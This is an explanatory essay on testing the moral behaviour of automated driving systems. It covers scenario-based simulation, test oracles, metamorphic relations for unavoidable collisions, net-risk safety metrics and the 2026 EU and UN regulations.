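# Testing the Moral Behaviour of Automated Driving Systems

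## How automated driving is tested, and what a moral test would add

Moral testing of automated driving is the attempt to find out whether a self-driving vehicle treats people acceptably, especially in how it distributes danger among them. The field is small and recent. Engineers already check that such vehicles reach their destination, obey traffic law and avoid crashes. A vehicle can pass these checks and still leave less room for cyclists than for lorries where the law allows it, which many people would call wrong.

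An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. This definition closely follows *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Under the regulation, the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road, signalling and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. The stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, can limit the system to particular roads, weather or times of day.

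The regulation also divides the driving task by timescale. Steering corrections and emergency braking take milliseconds, while choosing a lane, accepting a gap or overtaking takes seconds. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), reworded both categories and listed choosing a speed among the slower decisions. Much of what a moral test would examine is decided on the slower timescale, including how close to pass and whom to let go first.

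A UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One proposal submitted to the forum requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

### From scenario to verdict

Those three settings differ mainly in how much the tester controls. On a public road the tester can't control the other traffic, and rare events seldom occur, as Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. A closed track gives more control, and a simulator gives the most. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, says simulation is central because exhaustive testing in the real world would be costly and dangerous.

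A simulated test starts from a scenario, which describes a road, its users and their movements. Ničković distinguishes four levels of abstraction, from functional through abstract and logical to concrete. A functional scenario can be a plain sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". The abstract version puts the same content in machine-readable form, and the logical version gives ranges for speeds and distances. The concrete version fixes every value and is the only one that can be run.

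*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example test file. The file loads a map of San Francisco and places a Lincoln MKZ on it as the ego vehicle, the vehicle that the ADS under test controls. It also places two pedestrians a little under 30 metres from the car and about 4 metres apart, and gives each a body model, a position and a speed.

The simulator then advances in small steps of time. At each step it supplies the ADS with information about the surroundings, the ADS returns commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the simulator works out where everything has moved. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the tester fixes the starting state of the ego vehicle, q₀, and the states of all the other road users, s₀ to sₙ. The ADS supplies the rest, q₁ to qₙ. That sequence of positions and speeds is the recorded trajectory. Tang and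 colleagues compress the whole process into one function, π = ADS(s), where s is the scenario and π the resulting record. (Terminology varies: Li and colleagues call the input a "test case" and keep "scenario" for the complete run.)

A test oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour passes or fails. Many driving oracles are very simple. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a common one, the out-of-bound metric, under which a car fails if it leaves its lane. Under another, a run fails if the distance between the car and a pedestrian falls to zero. For automated valet parking, the amended EU regulation makes the approval authority responsible for setting the pass and fail criteria.

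Li and colleagues distinguish two ways a badly chosen oracle or scenario can mislead. False acceptance happens when the test is too easy to pass. For example, if a car meets a green light at a distance where it need not change speed, driving through doesn't show whether it would have stopped for a red one. False rejection happens when no vehicle with the same brakes and steering could handle the scenario. They recommend keeping only scenarios in which at least one feasible manoeuvre succeeds. This is sensible for safety testing, but it also removes every scenario in which a collision is certain and the only open question is who is hit. A test suite built on this advice therefore provides no evidence about such cases.

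### Functional, safety and non-functional properties

Functional testing checks that the system performs its driving tasks, such as stopping at a red light and reaching the destination. Safety testing checks that it avoids collisions and keeps the risk of harm below an accepted level. A typical safety test sends a pedestrian across the car's path. Non-functional properties, such as comfort, concern how the system performs its tasks. Two cars can complete the same trip without incident, but one may brake so sharply that its passengers feel ill.

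Authors make these distinctions differently. Tang and colleagues class collision avoidance as functional and morality as non-functional, along with robustness, comfort and interpretability. In the EU regulation, "functional safety" means only the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and has little to do with functional testing.

Software engineers have a standard catalogue of such qualities, ISO/IEC 25010. Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, a paper on generative AI, argue that ethics is missing from it, and that this leaves testers without an established way to measure ethical quality. They list eight characteristics, among them usability and portability. That is the older list. In the second edition, ISO/IEC (2023) renamed those two "interaction capability" and "flexibility" and added safety, which makes nine. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a reference page for software architects,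 gives the full current set:

- functional suitability
- performance efficiency
- compatibility
- interaction capability
- reliability
- security
- maintainability
- flexibility
- safety

So the paper's list is out of date, but its point still holds. The new safety characteristic is about avoiding harm to people, property and the environment, and its five subdivisions include fail-safe behaviour and hazard warnings. None of the five covers who bears the harm that remains. The nearest candidates among the subdivisions in arc42's *q42 for iso users* are "inclusivity", which belongs to interaction with users, and "accountability", which belongs to security.

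A companion standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, does contain an ethical entry. It defines "societal and ethical risk mitigation" as the degree to which a system mitigates potential risk to society, and a note to the definition lists fairness, privacy, respect for the rule of law and several other themes (ISO/IEC, 2023). ISO/IEC have since drafted a second edition. An engineer could cite this entry as a reason to test a car's moral behaviour, but could not use the definition to decide whether a particular swerve should pass.

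The guidance written specifically for driving has a similar gap. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets out a framework for using scenarios to evaluate safety. It excludes non-safety matters such as comfort and traffic flow, and applies only to limited-access highways, where cars rarely meet pedestrians or cyclists.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

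The oracle problem is the difficulty of automatically determining the correct outcome of a test. It affects ordinary software too. A program that forecasts the weather or simulates a bridge may produce a number that nobody can check independently, because the program was written to find out what that number is.

Metamorphic testing is one way around this. The tester checks whether the outputs of two tests have the relation they should, instead of checking one output against a known answer. Take a program that computes the sine of an angle in radians. A tester without a table of sines cannot say what sin(1.2) should be. But sin x equals sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, roughly 1.94, and compare the results. If the programmer confused radians with degrees, the program will return about 0.021 for the first input and 0.034 for the second. These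 should be equal, so the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing either true value.

The equation is the metamorphic relation, 1.2 is the source test and 1.94 is the follow-up test. A violation of the relation reveals a fault, but outputs can satisfy it and still be wrong. For example, a program that returns minus the sine always satisfies the relation, although its output is wrong for almost every angle.

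For driving, the source is a scenario and the follow-up is an altered copy. For example, a car approaches a stationary white lorry in the source and a blue one in the follow-up, and it should brake in much the same way in both. The comparison needs a tolerance because two runs of a driving system seldom agree to the centimetre. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues note in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* that autonomous systems are typically stochastic. A tester who sees a difference after one pair of runs should therefore repeat both before attributing it to the colour.

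Tang and colleagues apply the method to morality using relations between scenarios that differ in who is on the road. They choose it because it needs no predefined right answer. But the moral oracle problem is harder than the one for sines. Every angle has a sine, whether or not the tester knows it, and the relation follows from a theorem. People may disagree about whether a car should swerve and endanger one person to spare another, even when they know all the facts. A metamorphic relation narrows that disagreement, since it is easier to agree that skin colour should make no difference than to agree on who should be hit, but somebody still has to justify the relation.

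Akintunde and colleagues call defining a rigorous oracle "highly non-trivial" even within a fixed ethical framework, because the oracle has to give verdicts on conflicting concerns.

### Where driving has moral content

The most discussed case is the unavoidable collision, in which no available manoeuvre prevents every collision, though the vehicle may still affect who is hit or how hard. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no delay in reacting. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, a car that only brakes will hit them at about 29 km/h. Steering away may avoid the pedestrian but hit someone else.

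Tang and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot stop in time. It will hit two pedestrians if it goes straight on and endanger its two passengers if it swerves. The passengers might expect their car to protect them, but the pedestrians also have a claim to protection because they are on a crossing and following the rules. Tang and colleagues accept that such events are unlikely but argue that, with enough vehicles on the road, some will happen.

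Far more often, an ordinary manoeuvre moves risk from one person to another and nobody is hurt. Risk here means the probability that a road user is hit multiplied by the expected severity of the harm. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with a motorcycle coming the other way, and that keeping close to the cyclist gives the cyclist a risk of 6 units and the motorcyclist a risk of 1. If moving half a metre towards the middle changes those figures to 3 and 4, the total risk is still 7.

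Almost every run of this scenario ends without contact, so a collision oracle passes both positions. A test based on total risk cannot distinguish them either. The EU regulation's definition of "unreasonable risk" uses such a total, comparing the overall risk for occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle. Yet the cyclist bears twice as much risk in one position as in the other, and the car will make a choice like this on most trips through a town.

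Rules can also conflict. Akintunde and colleagues describe a vehicle that receives a message from an approaching ambulance and must work out how to give way. Giving way might mean damaging another car or mounting a kerb where someone is standing. To turn this into a test, they assign rough values: −2 for hitting a person, −1 for failing to give way to the ambulance, and −0.5 for damaging a car. The oracle compares the vehicle's action with the best one available, allowing a small margin.

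A vehicle that blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car fails, because blocking scores −1 and the damage only −0.5, but one that blocks it because the only way past would kill or seriously injure a pedestrian passes, because that harm scores −2. A functional test that checked only whether the vehicle gave way would not distinguish the two. The verdicts also depend on the numbers chosen, since both vehicles would pass if damage to a car were valued at −1.5 or if the margin were widened to half a point. Akintunde and colleagues offer their values only as a rough indication of the rules' relative importance.

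### What "morality" means in these tests

Here "morality" refers to whether the behaviour is acceptable. It does not imply that the vehicle is a moral agent, meaning something that understands reasons and can deserve blame. Akintunde and colleagues set that question aside as philosophical, and hold that tools for evaluating a machine's decisions are useful whatever the answer. Tang and colleagues write of the "moral decision-making" of an ADS, but their method needs only the recorded trajectories. A tester can judge a trajectory unacceptable without deciding who is responsible for it, as an inspector can with a staircase.

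The harder disagreement is about the oracle: what a moral test should measure, and against whose standard. A tester could record who gets hit, add up the risk to each road user, score the rules that a trajectory breaks, or compare the behaviour with what the people affected would accept. One could also argue that a good safety test already covers everything worth covering. The standard might come from legislators, engineers, surveys of the public or the people exposed to the danger. Akintunde and colleagues expect these groups to disagree, so their framework lets each stakeholder test against a separate ethical model.

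## The view that safety testing is enough

Hitting someone is ordinarily the worst thing a car can do to them. On one view, a vehicle that rarely hits anyone therefore meets most of a driver's moral obligations, and a separate moral test would add little.

The case for this view starts with how many crashes automated driving could prevent. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. The department also cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. There were also 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists are the people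 a moral tester would worry about most, and ordinary crash prevention seems to have protected them well. The department notes that Waymo's figures come from one operator and may not hold for others.

Safety is also easier to measure than morality. Testers can count collisions and calculate impact speeds, and almost everyone agrees that both should be low. Testers of moral behaviour have to start with questions that people disagree about, such as whether passengers have a stronger claim to protection than pedestrians. If a fleet would save lives, delaying it to settle those questions would lead to deaths it could have prevented. The department makes a similar argument against a very demanding safety standard, which it expects would delay deployment and its benefits.

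The department's preferred standard is a careful and competent human driver. This is higher than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. The department later commissioned six public workshops, where participants gave the standard moderate support, and supported it more once they understood that it was above average. Many also found its wording ambiguous. These results are some evidence that the public accepts the standard, although the consultation's respondents were self-selected and six workshops are a small sample.

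### The UN rules of 2026

Regulators have built the same idea into the global ADS rules, which the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are two texts under two treaties, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It comes under a 1958 treaty that provides for countries to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it takes effect on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

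The global technical regulation comes under a 1998 treaty, to which the United States also belongs. According to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), such a regulation does not change national law by itself. Each country decides through its own procedures what to adopt, and may set stricter rules. The firm's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own regulations, though American regulators may still borrow its ideas.

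The technical regulation centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its vehicle copes with pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans as well as a careful driver would, and support the claim with test results. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring its vehicles after they go on sale. The draft that Sidley describes sets qualitative performance requirements, with no numerical thresholds. The vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to make any unavoidable collision less severe. At a meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the two texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs'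 *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The main yardstick is the same careful driver, since Regulation 185 requires an ADS to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver", as the Department for Transport notes. The regulation describes this as a general concept, and regulators have been drafting guidance on how to apply it. Under the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may use a reference driver (a model or data set that represents a good human driver), assess behaviours, or combine the two. The draft does not presume that any one approach is better than the others.

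British and Dutch authorities are working on the behavioural approach. In Britain, the driving-test agency and the vehicle approval authority have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch approval authority is considering comparing automated systems with drivers good enough to enter examiner training.

The choice of approach could make a moral difference. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare and nothing goes wrong. A driving examiner would probably mark it down. Comparing the car with a reference driver defined only by a reaction time and a braking force would not reveal the problem, because the car never needed to brake. The draft guidance allows manufacturers to use either approach, so the same habit could count against one vehicle but not another.

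### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, uses reference drivers of this kind. Approved in 2021, it covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways, and requires that they not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines a situation as reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of meeting it on real roads is above some threshold, and a collision as preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid it.

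Regulators simulate a careful and competent driver to find out which collisions one could avoid. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes the regulation's model. When the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 2 seconds, the simulated driver waits 0.6 seconds and then brakes progressively harder, reaching a deceleration of 7.59 metres per second squared after another 0.6 seconds.

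If a car is travelling at 108 km/h on a motorway and another vehicle pulls in ahead at a steady 72 km/h, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The simulated driver needs about 15.5 metres to match the other vehicle's speed without touching it. If the vehicle pulls in 18 metres ahead, the crash is preventable, and an automated system that hits the vehicle fails the test. If it pulls in 12 metres ahead, the simulated driver also crashes, at a closing speed of about 26 km/h. The automated system is then expected only to make the crash less severe.

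Which crashes count as preventable depends on the model. De Gelder and Op den Camp also describe a model, based on another paragraph of the same regulation, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared. This model needs just under 12 metres to avoid a crash in this example, so the 12-metre crash becomes preventable.

Both models respond only when danger is close, whereas a good human driver often eases off earlier. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared them with two others, including one that brakes gently in anticipation. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable crashes. The anticipating model was also the best of the four at classifying situations from real traffic data, and it was included in a proposal to amend the regulation.

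The way testers simplify a scenario can also affect the results. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways, along with several hundred cases of a leading vehicle braking or moving out of the lane. They simulated each at ten following distances, once with the recorded movements and once in simplified form. In the regulation's simplified cut-in, the other vehicle holds a constant forward speed, though real drivers may slow down as they pull in. The choice of simplification significantly affected which runs failed.

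Whether a crash counts as unpreventable depends partly on how much the regulator requires of the car. A defender of safety testing can accept this and call for a stricter standard, for instance one that requires anticipation. That would be an improvement and would reduce the number of cases in which anyone has to choose between victims. But these models define a careful driver by a reaction time and a braking curve, and they include nothing about who is in danger. They therefore leave out most of the consideration for other people that "careful" implies in ordinary speech.

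### Two fleets with the same total

Totals have a similar limitation. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles asks manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests an indicative figure for bringing a system to market of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission left the footnote unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

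The figure is fairly strict. At an average of 30 miles per hour, it allows one death per 300 million miles. Human drivers have recently had about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK.

Suppose two automated fleets each run for 10⁸ hours, doing the same work on the same streets, and each causes ten deaths. The made-up figures below also show what manually driven vehicles would have done over the same hours.

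| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fleet B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Manual driving | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both fleets meet the indicative figure and are safer overall than manual driving, which is the comparison the EU definition of unreasonable risk uses. But fleet B kills 50% more pedestrians than human drivers would, and nearly all of its benefit goes to the people riding in it. Other parts of the EU regulation protect people outside the vehicle, but a manufacturer that looked only at overall safety would have no reason to prefer fleet A.

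If deaths were published by type of road user, the difference would be obvious after 10⁸ hours of driving, but a thousand vehicles running ten hours a day would take about 27 years to reach that total. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target partly because early deployments will be too small to support statistically significant conclusions. Death counts therefore can't show a pattern like fleet B's before the vehicles are on the road, but a test that measured how much room each vehicle gives pedestrians might.

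### Koopman and Widen's case against net risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, give the fullest criticism of judging safety by total harm. They criticise "positive risk balance", the principle that automated vehicles are acceptable if they do less harm overall than human drivers. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they agree that doing less harm overall is necessary but argue that it is far from sufficient.

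Koopman and Widen argue that it is hard to compare automated cars fairly with human drivers. A new automated car on quiet city streets in good weather will look safe beside the average human driver, whose car is older and who also drives at dusk and in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. It is also unclear how large an improvement the public wants. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance might take a hundredfold improvement.

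A good overall crash record can also hide the harm done by a bad computer driver, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose an older fleet has 100 crashes, and fitting automatic emergency braking would cut this to 80. If a manufacturer fits the braking and adds a computer driver that brings the number back up to 90, it can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes, even though there would have been fewer still with the braking alone. Koopman and Widen point to an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, although the cars still did much better than the national fleet.

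Their moral objection concerns the transfer of risk. In one hypothetical case, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Another paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), describes a case in which total deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If 100 people used to die, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, 40 of them pedestrians. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject such results, especially where the people put at greater risk are already vulnerable, such as road workers, children, older people, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. They propose the condition that no net risk be transferred to disadvantaged or vulnerable groups.

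A total can also hide negligence, meaning a failure to take the care that a sensible person would take. Having saved many lives elsewhere would not excuse a human driver in court for running a red light and killing someone on a crossing. Koopman and Widen think a computer driver's record shouldn't excuse it for doing the same. In a similar real case in the United States, a manufacturer recalled a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study showed that rolling through reduced rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine that its designers had programmed to break the law.

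They do not want safety to depend on legal blame alone. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being at fault. They would therefore require the vehicle to cause fewer crashes than human drivers do, and also to be involved in fewer crashes overall. In another example, based on a real incident, a robotaxi turns across the path of a speeding car because it predicts that the car will turn off. The car carries straight on, and the robotaxi stops in front of it. The speeding driver is partly to blame, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited.

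Koopman and Widen add three conditions. Manufacturers should follow the industry's safety standards and deal with each dangerous behaviour separately instead of offsetting it against good performance elsewhere. They should also address ethical concerns, such as whether they test immature vehicles in poor neighbourhoods or leave test drivers to take the blame for design faults.

Koopman and Widen admit that their hypothetical cases are extreme, and the Waymo figures give no sign that risk has shifted onto pedestrians or cyclists. But that reassurance comes from separate figures for each group, which Koopman and Widen ask for, and the 85% reduction alone could not have provided it. Their argument is weaker when they appeal, as they often do, to what the public will accept. They offer little evidence on that, and people can accept an unfair arrangement or reject a fair one. The case against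 fleet B doesn't need the appeal, because the pedestrians it kills get almost nothing in return for the extra danger.

### Widening the definition of safety

A defender of safety testing can reply that this shows only that some people define safety too narrowly. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, already defines unreasonable risk as risk unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". On a broad reading of that definition, shifting danger onto pedestrians is unsafe.

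Koopman and Widen want the same outcome but don't trust the generous reading. A company that mainly wants to comply will read a definition in whatever way costs it least, so they would rewrite the definitions. A vehicle would have acceptable safety when it meets a set of safety constraints, and the manufacturer would show this in a safety case. Low overall risk would be one constraint, and others could limit the risk faced by a particular group or forbid a type of behaviour. They would also redefine risk to include patterns of loss, so that a series of small harms to the same group could matter more than if each harm were assessed separately.

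This would cover problems that a collision count misses. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Often the vehicle had stopped because it could not determine how to proceed, which looks safe if the test only checks for collisions. A constraint could require the vehicle to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on.

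The British draft principles partly support this view, because the Department for Transport treats how risk is distributed among road users as part of safety. Under the principles, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

Regulators have also made moral choices in setting ordinary technical limits. The EU regulation sets how late another vehicle must cut in for a crash to be excusable. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, an automated vehicle with belted passengers must avoid the crash if the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the figure is 3.63 seconds because the formula uses a gentler braking rate. But if the person at risk is a pedestrian or cyclist, the formula uses firm braking even when passengers are standing. In effect, the European Commission accepts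 a greater danger of falls on board to protect pedestrians and cyclists, but not to protect people in other cars.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that safety rules can't express moral concerns.

It does not say how to check them. Someone has to decide which groups to compare and what increase in risk is disproportionate. If a fleet cut the risk to its passengers by 80% and the risk to cyclists by 5%, neither group would be worse off, but people could still disagree about whether the vehicles were treating cyclists fairly.

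Someone also has to decide whose harm counts. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss the proposal further.

After regulators settle such questions, testers still need evidence. A constraint on the risk to cyclists is of little use before deployment unless someone measures that risk in runs where nobody is hit. Safety engineers would then need the same scenarios and measurements as moral testers, so it would matter little whether the work was called safety testing or moral testing.

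Widening the definition of safety also has a limit. A car that drives through a puddle and soaks the people at a bus stop has behaved badly but injured nobody. Koopman and Widen's definition of loss includes "negative societal externalities", which might cover wet clothes. If it does, "safety" covers nearly everything a considerate driver would think about, and engineers would need a separate term for preventing deaths.

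Some crashes also cannot be prevented. A requirement to make collisions less severe does not settle what the car should do when it can reduce the harm to its passengers or to a pedestrian, but not to both. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule for such cases, that once the vehicle is likely to hurt someone, it may not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even to save several passengers. A manufacturer could write that rule into a safety case, but a tester would have to build scenarios in which somebody is certain to be hit to check that the vehicle follows it.

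## Testing choices in unavoidable collisions

Tang and colleagues proposed a method at a 2025 software engineering workshop for building and judging scenarios in which a driving system cannot avoid hitting someone. Their paper is short and closer to a design with two demonstrations than to a full study, but it is probably the most direct attempt so far to test how a system behaves in that situation.

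Tang and colleagues start from the claim that there are no universal moral principles. People want different things from a car depending on their culture, age, education, income, politics and religion. Moral principles are also expressed in everyday language, while a simulator outputs positions and speeds.

Metamorphic testing seemed to help with both problems, because it needs no agreed right answer and testers can write its relations as formulas. To find relations that most people would accept, Tang and colleagues looked for "moral meta-principles" (common-sense rules with wide support). They drew on the Moral Machine (an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare), a German commission's ethics code and two psychological theories of human values.

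### Four principles and their formulas

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical metamorphic relation into an input relation and an output relation. The input relation specifies how two inputs may differ, and the output relation specifies how their outputs should then correspond.

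The equal-treatment principle fits this form. It holds that an ADS should seek equitable treatment for different individuals, and its formula is:

∀ sᵢ, sⱼ: r(sᵢ) = r(sⱼ) ∧ p(sᵢ) ≠ p(sⱼ) → π(sᵢ) = π(sⱼ)

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The two scenarios are sᵢ and sⱼ. The function r(s) gives the attributes that may properly affect driving, such as speed, and p(s) gives the protected ones, such as gender, age, skin tone and height. The recorded trajectory is π(s).

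Suppose that in the source scenario a car approaches a crossing at 100 km/h with a woman straight ahead and a girl in the lane to the left. The follow-up swaps the woman and the girl but keeps the road, the positions and all the speeds the same. If the car steers left in the source and hits the girl, it should also steer left in the follow-up and hit the woman. If it instead drives straight on and hits the girl again, the two trajectories differ and the pair violates the relation. Tang and colleagues call such a pair an "immoral-revealing test case". Under their formula, the violation is the change in trajectory when the two people swap places, regardless of whom the car hits.

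Requiring identical driving is a strict reading of "equitable treatment". A careful driver gives a small child at the kerb more room than an adult, because the child is more likely to run out, but doing so violates the formula. Such caution may come too late in an unavoidable collision, but the formula applies to every scenario.

The second principle puts human life before animal life:

∀ s: c(s) = (hum, pet) → Pr[HUM = 1] < Pr[PET = 1]

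The function c(s) gives the kinds of character present, here a human and a pet. HUM = 1 means that the car hits the human, PET = 1 means that it hits the pet, and Pr is the probability of each event. The car must be less likely to hit the human than the pet.

The third asks for the fewest casualties:

∀ s: l₁(s) < l₂(s) → Cas(π(s)) ≤ l₁(s)

One lane has l₁ people and the other has a larger number, l₂. Cas is the number of casualties the car causes. With one person in the first lane and three in the second, the car may cause at most one casualty. Tang and colleagues keep age, gender and other attributes the same in both lanes.

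The last principle tells the car to consider who is obeying traffic law. In support, Tang and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of respondents would have hit a girl crossing on red rather than swerve into an elderly woman crossing on green. The formula is:

∀ s: v₁(s) = True ∧ v₂(s) = False → Pr₁[HUM = 1] > Pr₂[HUM = 1]

The values v₁ and v₂ are true if the pedestrians in lanes 1 and 2, respectively, are breaking the rules, and false if they are following them. Pr₁ and Pr₂ are the probabilities that the car hits someone in lane 1 and in lane 2.

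Only the equal-treatment formula compares two scenarios. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (2022) distinguishes a metamorphic relation, which needs at least two executions, from an invariant, which every execution must satisfy. By that definition, the casualty formula is an invariant. The animal and traffic-law formulas compare two probabilities within one scenario, so testing them requires many runs of that scenario but no altered copy of it.

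This weakens the case for the method, because every formula except the equal-treatment one depends on people agreeing about whom the car should hit. Tan and colleagues make a similar distinction for generative AI between fairness testing, which compares groups, and ethics testing, which alters a harmless prompt to invite harmful content and checks whether the system still produces it. In ethics testing, the tester knows before the run that the system should refuse.

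The strict inequalities cause another problem, because a car that always stops in time does not satisfy them. It hits the human and the pet each with probability 0, and since 0 is not less than 0, it violates the animal formula. It violates the traffic-law formula for the same reason, and a manufacturer could make it pass that formula by having it hit a few people who cross on red. Tang and colleagues intend the formulas for collisions that the car cannot avoid, so a tester can easily fix this by counting only the runs in which the car hits exactly one party and checking whether that party is the human in fewer than half of them.

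The casualty formula does not account for probability. A car might have to choose between hitting one person for certain and steering towards three people, with a 10% chance of hitting them all and a 90% chance of missing. Steering towards the three gives 0.3 expected casualties instead of 1, but the car would violate the formula in about one run in ten because it would hit all three.

The principles also have no order of priority. If one person crosses on green in one lane and two cross on red in the other, the casualty principle favours hitting the one and the traffic-law principle favours hitting the two. Keeping other attributes equal avoids such conflicts but leaves them untested. None of the four formulas determines whom the car should protect in the paper's opening dilemma, which has two passengers on one side and two pedestrians on the other.

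### From scenario file to stored violation

Tang and colleagues describe each scenario in a language that extends SCENEST. According to *TARGET* (2023), a paper on generating scenarios from traffic rules, SCENEST belongs to a testing framework called AVUnit, which has a separate language for writing oracles.

The San Francisco example file contains a male pedestrian, Presley, who walks at a speed of 1.0, and a female pedestrian, Pamela, who walks at 0.8. If a tester swaps only their body models, each position keeps its walking speed, and comparing the two runs isolates the effect of gender. If the tester swaps the pedestrians themselves, their speeds move with them, and a change in the car's path could be a reasonable response to the faster walker.

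The framework first samples source scenarios from an existing pool. It then alters an attribute that one of the formulas covers: a protected trait, the kind of character, the number of people in a lane, or whether they are obeying the law. The simulator runs the original and altered scenarios with the same ADS, and the framework checks the recordings against the formulas. It stores the scenarios if the recordings violate a formula, and otherwise uses the recordings to guide the next mutation.

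Tang and colleagues do not specify how that guidance works, but two of them had already helped build a tool that offers a model. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a harmless change, such as a small obstacle at the edge of a lane, makes a car abandon its best route. The tool scores each altered scenario partly by how far the car's path has moved from the original, then alters the highest-scoring scenarios further. It ignores runs that end in a collision, since ordinary safety tests already catch those, whereas a version for moral testing would search only those runs.

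### The woman, the girl and the boar

Tang and colleagues ran their demonstrations in VIRES VTD, a commercial driving simulator, using its built-in driving system. They placed a woman on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl in the left lane. To make a collision unavoidable, they gave the car a high initial speed, such as 100 km/h. They report a "clear trend" for the car to spare the woman and hit the girl. In another scenario, they put a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian.

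The paper presents these cases as illustrations. It does not report violation rates, the number of runs or the distance to the crossing. The project's website, *ads moral testing*, shows the same two cases and promises more, but had added none by February 2026. The demonstrations therefore show that the procedure can produce troubling outcomes, but not how often this driving system produces them.

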